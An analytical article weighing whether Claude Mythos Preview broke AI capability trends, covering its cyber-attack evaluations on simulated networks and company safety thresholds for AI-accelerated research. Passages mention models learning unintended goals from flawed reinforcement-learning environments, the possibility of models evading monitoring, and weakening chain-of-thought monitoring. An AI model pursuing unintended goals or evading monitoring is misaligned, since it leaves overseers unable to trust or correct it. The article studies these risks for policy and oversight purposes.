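Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that the break was specific to Anthropic. He converted the AECI scores to Epoch AI's scale and added other companies' models. In his chart, as Mowshowitz describes it, Claude models had consistently trailed OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead without departing from the industry's trend. Greenblatt disputed that this analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but considered earlier Claude models the right comparison for forecasting. If Claude models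 tend to score low on this index for reasons unrelated to their general ability, a Claude model that scores well has improved more than its rank suggests.

Point Estimate got results similar to Naam's. Compared with Claude models alone, Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead. Its score converts to about 161 on the ECI, which puts it 1.6 months ahead of the industry, with a range from 1 month behind to 4 months ahead. Two estimates from published benchmark scores gave leads of one and two months. The line Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models in September reaches just under 160 in early April, which also implies a lead of about a month.

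One weakness of the conversion is that it assumes the old relationship between the two indices held for a new kind of model. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic tasks (in which a model works through many steps by itself), while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics for the best models. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models differ most from their general level in programming and mathematics. Todd also reports that a scaling error by Anthropic probably made 161 slightly too high. A large lead over the whole industry in general capability therefore seems unlikely, though Mythos Preview may have had one in programming.

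Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI assistance had not doubled its rate of progress:

- Staff told interviewers that the main advances came from human research.
- Any help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier, weaker models.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so overall progress would speed up by less than a factor of two.
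- Early reports that the model had made major discoveries shrank when Anthropic investigated them.

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought the second reason pointed the wrong way. If weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause a larger one. He also doubted the fourfold figure and put the gain at about 1.55. His own rough model gives

2/3 × 4^0.55 + 1/3 = 1.8

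for a true fourfold speed-up of all staff work, where two-thirds is the share of progress that comes from better algorithms. That is below two, as Anthropic said. But on his model a speed-up of about 5.3 would be enough to double progress, whereas Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Neither objection shows that AI caused the jump in April. The first reason is the most direct evidence that it did not, but Anthropic withheld the details from the public.

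### Size and price

Anthropic did not publish Mythos Preview's size or training compute. The model cost about five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, and Todd infers from this that it was about five times as large. Price is only a rough guide to size, because a company can also charge more when computing power is scarce.

Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before the announcement, first guessed that Anthropic had used 10^27 operations to train the model. He later lowered this to about 5 × 10^26. He assumed that a third of a data centre capable of 1.7 × 10^27 operations a month had worked on it for three months at 30% efficiency:

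1.7 × 10^27 × 1/3 × 3 × 0.3 = 5 × 10^26.

Every factor except the capacity is a guess, so an error of two or three times in either direction would not be surprising.

A rough calculation suggests that size could explain the whole departure from Anthropic's trend. Training compute grows in proportion to model size times the amount of training text. A model five times as large needs 5 times the compute if the amount of text stays the same, and 25 times if the text grows in proportion. To account for the 5.8-point departure, each tenfold increase in compute would have to add between 4 and 8 points.

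This is plausible. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms add a further factor of ten, which was Epoch AI's guess. Effective compute then grows by 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the industry's 14 points a year come to nearly 9 points per order of magnitude. The calculation does not prove that size was the cause, because it assumes that a point on one index equals a point on the other, and nobody outside Anthropic can place the model on a measured curve.

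Opus 4.7's result fits this explanation. Anthropic released this smaller model nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it scored within about a point of the old trend. If a new method had improved all of Anthropic's models equally, Opus 4.7 should have jumped too, unless Anthropic had trained it too early to benefit.

Todd considered an unusually large training run one of the two most likely explanations, the other being chance or catching up. He noted that Anthropic could not keep increasing compute at that rate. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos Preview was on trend after allowing for its size and the time that had passed, but he thought the renewed ability to make models larger and still get good results was itself a break. Anthropic's statement that human research produced the gains is compatible with this view, because that research may have made the larger model work.

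Mythos Preview's higher price per token does not always make it more expensive to use. On a web-research benchmark, it used about a fifth as many tokens as Opus 4.6, so the cost was roughly the same. In security, Point Estimate found GPT-5.5 four to five times cheaper per token and expected it to do substantially better than Mythos Preview on an equal budget. That comparison used results for the early checkpoint, so it may not hold for the April version.

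### A simulated network that no earlier model had finished

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had done so.

The average number of steps completed changed less, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. Point Estimate notes that Opus 4.6's best attempt had already reached step 28, so part of the contrast between zero passes and three comes from the pass mark, as Scott Alexander argued about Mythos in general.

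Ten attempts is also a small sample. If two models were equally good and had three successes between them in twenty attempts, ten each, the chance that all three belonged to the newer model would be about 10%. The stronger checkpoint's result is much harder to explain by chance. It finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts, and the chance that all six successes would belong to the newer of two equally good models is about 0.5%. It also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the early checkpoint never did. GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts.

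The threshold matters in practice because an attack that stops at step 28 has not taken over the network. But the simulation had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### More reported flaws and more money spent finding them

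Epoch AI counted serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview caused the increase, but Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching at the same time.

In May, organisations reported 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in an average month of 2025. If they spent the same amount on searching, they found 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar, but if they spent three times as much, they found only 1.2 times as many per dollar. Without spending figures, we can't tell from the count how much better the model was at finding flaws. The May count will also probably rise, since organisations often publish a flaw some time after finding it.

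Firefox's monthly figures make it a little easier to separate the causes. Wiblin reports 25 security fixes in January and about 65 a month in February and March, when engineers used Opus 4.6 with a special harness. In April there were 423, and by his rough count about 230 of those came from Mythos Preview working with the harness. He concludes that the harness and the new model were both large factors, though a change in the amount of searching could still account for part of the rise.

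The model found much less in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program. It reported one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This is weak evidence about the model's limits, because other AI tools had already searched the code and there may have been little left to find. The result does suggest that earlier models were good at this work. The security company AISLE likewise claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented.

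Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That can still save people a lot of work, since someone has to check every report.

### Who foresaw the ability and who foresaw the date

People who followed AI closely had expected models to become good at hacking. According to Mowshowitz, the software writer Patrick McKenzie called the general form of Mythos entirely unsurprising. Mowshowitz had also expected something like it fairly soon, but he thought its timing and suddenness surprised even people at Anthropic. Most other people, including those in government, had not expected the ability at all.

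Just before the announcement, Greenblatt recorded a 60% chance that within six months the best AI could break into one of the ten most important consumer programs without human help, given $1 million of computing and a well-designed harness. He gave 80% for a January 2026 version of such a program that nobody had since repaired with AI. These forecasts show that he took the ability seriously, but they don't fully test his foresight, because he already knew from a leak that Mythos existed. Mowshowitz's *AI #162* had described the leak as revealing a model larger than Opus and a step change in security skills.

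The closest thing to a forecast of the date is AISI's February estimate, which implied a steady doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both arrived ahead of that trend. AISI had not given a probability that a model this strong would appear by April, so nobody can calculate the surprisal.

After the announcement, some people overestimated the model. Wiblin called it "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth" but later withdrew the description. He thought there was about an even chance that its security skills had been overstated, but argued that a government should respond to what models can do and how fast they are improving, whether or not one model was a large jump. In June, Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had released a similar model with safeguards and no catastrophe had followed. As Wiblin had noted before that release,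 an absence of visible disasters could mean that safeguards worked, that attackers were slow to adapt or that attacks went undetected, so it is weak evidence about the model's ability.

### The verdicts side by side

| Criterion | Compared with | Verdict on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Security trend since early 2025 | 7 months ahead (3 to 13) |
| Company trend | Earlier Claude models | 5 to 7 months ahead |
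| Industry trend | Best models from all companies | 1 to 2 months ahead, possibly on trend |
| Compute | Expected gain from a larger model | Possibly on trend, but no published compute |
| Threshold | Earlier models on AISI's first network | First to finish |
| Practical effect | Serious flaws reported in 2025 | 262% more in May, cause uncertain |
| Expectation | Views of close observers | Ability foreseen, date earlier than expected |

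Epoch AI's estimate of 7 months and Point Estimate's of 0.75 months conflict most clearly, because both measure the lead over the same kind of trend in security skills. The later estimate is better supported, since it includes the April version and benchmarks with room for higher scores. Anthropic and Greenblatt also disagree about how large a productivity gain is needed to double the rate of progress, and only better measurements inside Anthropic could settle that.

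Most of the other verdicts are compatible. A company that had been about four months behind the industry could train a much larger model and move slightly ahead. That would be a large jump relative to the company's own trend and a small one relative to the industry's, and the model might score exactly what its compute predicts. Mythos Preview could also have jumped further in security than in general capability, so a lead of seven months on one index does not contradict a lead of one or two months on another.

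For a company defending a network, the threshold and the security trend matter more than Anthropic's earlier position in the industry. For someone forecasting general AI progress, the industry trend in April gave little reason to expect a faster pace, and the company trend gave more, though only one model was above the line.

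## Written thresholds for acceleration in company safety policies

Analysts can report that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of one trend and close to another. But a company whose safety policy requires it to act once progress becomes fast enough needs a single answer, so it has to choose a measure, a baseline and a threshold in advance.

### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met by a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Under the version in force since July 2026, this requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be plausible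 that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9²) in a year.

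Progress crosses Anthropic's threshold only if it is twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Suppose the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, used to rise by 15 points a year. New ideas have become harder to find, so without AI it would now rise by only 7, but with AI it still rises by 15. Progress is then more than twice as fast as expected without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic revised the rule in July to exclude this case, because AI might only keep offsetting the slowdown. The company could therefore depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

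The requirement to beat the fastest earlier rate also matters. METR estimates that the AECI is growing 1.9 times as fast as its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's best stretch of three generations had run at 18 points a year instead of 15, the current rate of about 29 would be only 1.6 times as fast. The policy does not name an index or specify whether progress means that of Anthropic's own models or of the whole industry, for which METR's ratio was 1.4.

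Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the threshold. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk reports that cover this question. Once the threshold is met, outside reviewers must examine any risk report whose public version omits important information. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour.

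Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, rather than automatically. For instance, it would delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model and it could not yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained.

### The earlier trigger based on effective compute

In 2025 Anthropic's trigger was a dramatic acceleration in the "rate of effective scaling". To meet it, the effective compute of the world's most capable model had to grow as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at roughly 35-fold a year, so the trigger was growth of 35², or about 1,000-fold, in one year.

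That rule set a fixed period and a numerical threshold, but nobody can measure effective compute directly. If physical compute grew fourfold in a year, algorithms would have had to become 250 times as efficient to meet the threshold. Epoch AI found published estimates of the ordinary yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, so the choice of estimate could have determined whether the threshold was met.

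Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised the acceleration test in April and July. It said the April changes would better reflect its intent. In July it acknowledged that the threshold, meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". The current rule measures capability instead of effective compute but no longer has a fixed baseline period.

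### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in their 2025 versions, also have thresholds for acceleration:

| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Aggregate capabilities | Time taken for a generation of improvement | Pace of AI development |
| Baseline | Expected and fastest rates without much help from AI | 2024 | Historical rates, no years given |
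| Threshold | Twice as fast | Five times as fast, for several months | Substantially faster, no number given |
| Who judges | Anthropic's leadership | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google DeepMind's internal review bodies |
| What follows | Security, monitoring and outside review | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security and a safety review |

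OpenAI gives the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. The same step would therefore have taken about 20 weeks in 2024. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, lists AECI scores of 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3. A gain of 6.5 points in 20 weeks is about 17 points a year, and the same gain in four weeks is about 85. Anthropic's current rate of about 29 points a year is close to its own threshold but only a third of OpenAI's.

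OpenAI's rule is less likely to cause a false alarm, but it triggers late. If "several months" means three, a company would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting the condition. OpenAI partly compensates for this delay with an alternative trigger, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists.

### The dispute over Anthropic's August report

METR had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

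The dispute over the factor of 2 began in August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said AI had less than doubled the pace of progress, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast.

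METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the factor of 1.97 that METR reportedly calculated came from a leading indicator, which is meant to show acceleration before it appears in finished models. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. The two organisations therefore disagreed less about whether it had probably been crossed than about how openly Anthropic should have said that it was close.

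Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn across successive versions of its share offering prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It also stated in that version that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra, writing in her own name, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

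On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the rule covers expected as well as observed progress.

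Zinner points out that relying on expectations has an advantage, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and the material it kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists the July version of the rule as current.

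### Why 1.97 cannot settle the matter

A threshold of 2 separates estimates of 1.97 and 2.03, although no available measurement can distinguish them. METR's later AECI estimate had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which corresponds to a standard error of about 16%. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 was equally uncertain. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, someone with no earlier opinion should give a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2, compared with 54% for an estimate of 2.03.

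Analysts would need a standard error of about 0.9% to be 95% sure that a true factor of 1.97 was below 2. That would take roughly 300 times as many independent measurements, and no company releases enough models to provide them. Even then, the answer could change with the choice of benchmarks, baseline period or method of analysis.

The policy does not specify how sure Anthropic must be that progress has doubled. It uses the word "plausible" only for the cause of the doubling. Given the same estimate of 1.97, someone who requires the doubling only to be plausible would have declared the threshold met in August, while someone who requires it to be more likely than not could have waited.

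### False alarms and misses

The required probability should depend on the cost of each error. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real acceleration, and p the probability that the acceleration is real. Acting has the lower expected cost if

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the company should act once p exceeds 9%. If p is 46%, waiting makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 85% as harmful as a miss.

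Under Anthropic's policy, a false alarm would mostly lead to extra security work, better records and an outside review. These are expensive, but they would have some value even if the pace of progress had not doubled. If the company missed a real doubling, it would continue with safeguards designed for slower progress, and every three months of delay in noticing would bring three months' more progress than planned. The company could cancel unnecessary precautions later, but it might be unable to undo harm from a model it failed to monitor properly. It would therefore have been reasonable to declare the threshold met in August.

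The case would be weaker if the rule required a long halt to development. After a false alarm, a company could lose its position, and a less careful competitor might take the lead. Repeated false alarms would also make staff and governments less willing to act on the next one. Several thresholds would make sense, with light precautions at a low probability of acceleration and a halt only on stronger evidence. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

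### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as loss falls further.

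A rule like this doesn't require an estimate of how fast progress was before. If a company's loss falls seven times as fast as before, as OpenAI's has since early 2026, the company reaches the limit sooner. Pachocki also argues that loss works as a measure no matter how much of development AI has automated, so nobody has to determine whether AI caused the acceleration.

Limits on loss would also cover gains that a limit on training compute would miss. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers limits on loss because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Anthropic figures reported by 凤凰网 support this view, indicating that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

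But companies can't yet compare their losses directly. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a model divided the same text into 30% more tokens and predicted it equally well, its loss per token would be 0.58 instead of 0.76. The model would appear to have passed the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities, without being any better. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference, though models trained on similar text would still have an advantage.

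### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网 summarises them.

Loss does not reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on the AECI, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. This is a strong argument against relying on loss alone, but Pachocki had also called for other measurements.

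Companies could also manipulate the number. Kaplan argues that a company could adjust its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, and that it would give up almost nothing by avoiding the limit this way. Outside evaluators could check the test text and how the company calculated the loss, but they would find it harder to show that a change in training had no legitimate purpose.

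A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. At the 6.9 ECI points a year that Ivanov found among open-weight models with equal loss, a two-year freeze on loss would still allow nearly 14 points of progress. Companies could gain more by moving staff and computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan thinks this shift could also make AI less safe, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to teach a model goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise and receive rewards. It has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could slow one source of capability but increase reliance on reinforcement learning, which is more dangerous.

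Lorica notes another problem that Anthropic raised. Companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, then apply them all at once after meeting the milestone. Loss might then fall abruptly, much as gw thinks it did at OpenAI after a two-year backlog of research. A limit meant to slow progress could therefore cause a jump when companies lift it, unless the next limit were close enough to stop them again.

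Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI. Combining the measures would make it harder to gain capability unnoticed through reinforcement learning. But companies could also understate the added measures, for instance by testing a model with too little inference compute. Measuring the speedup in AI research also requires the same estimate of AI's contribution that Anthropic and METR found difficult to make.
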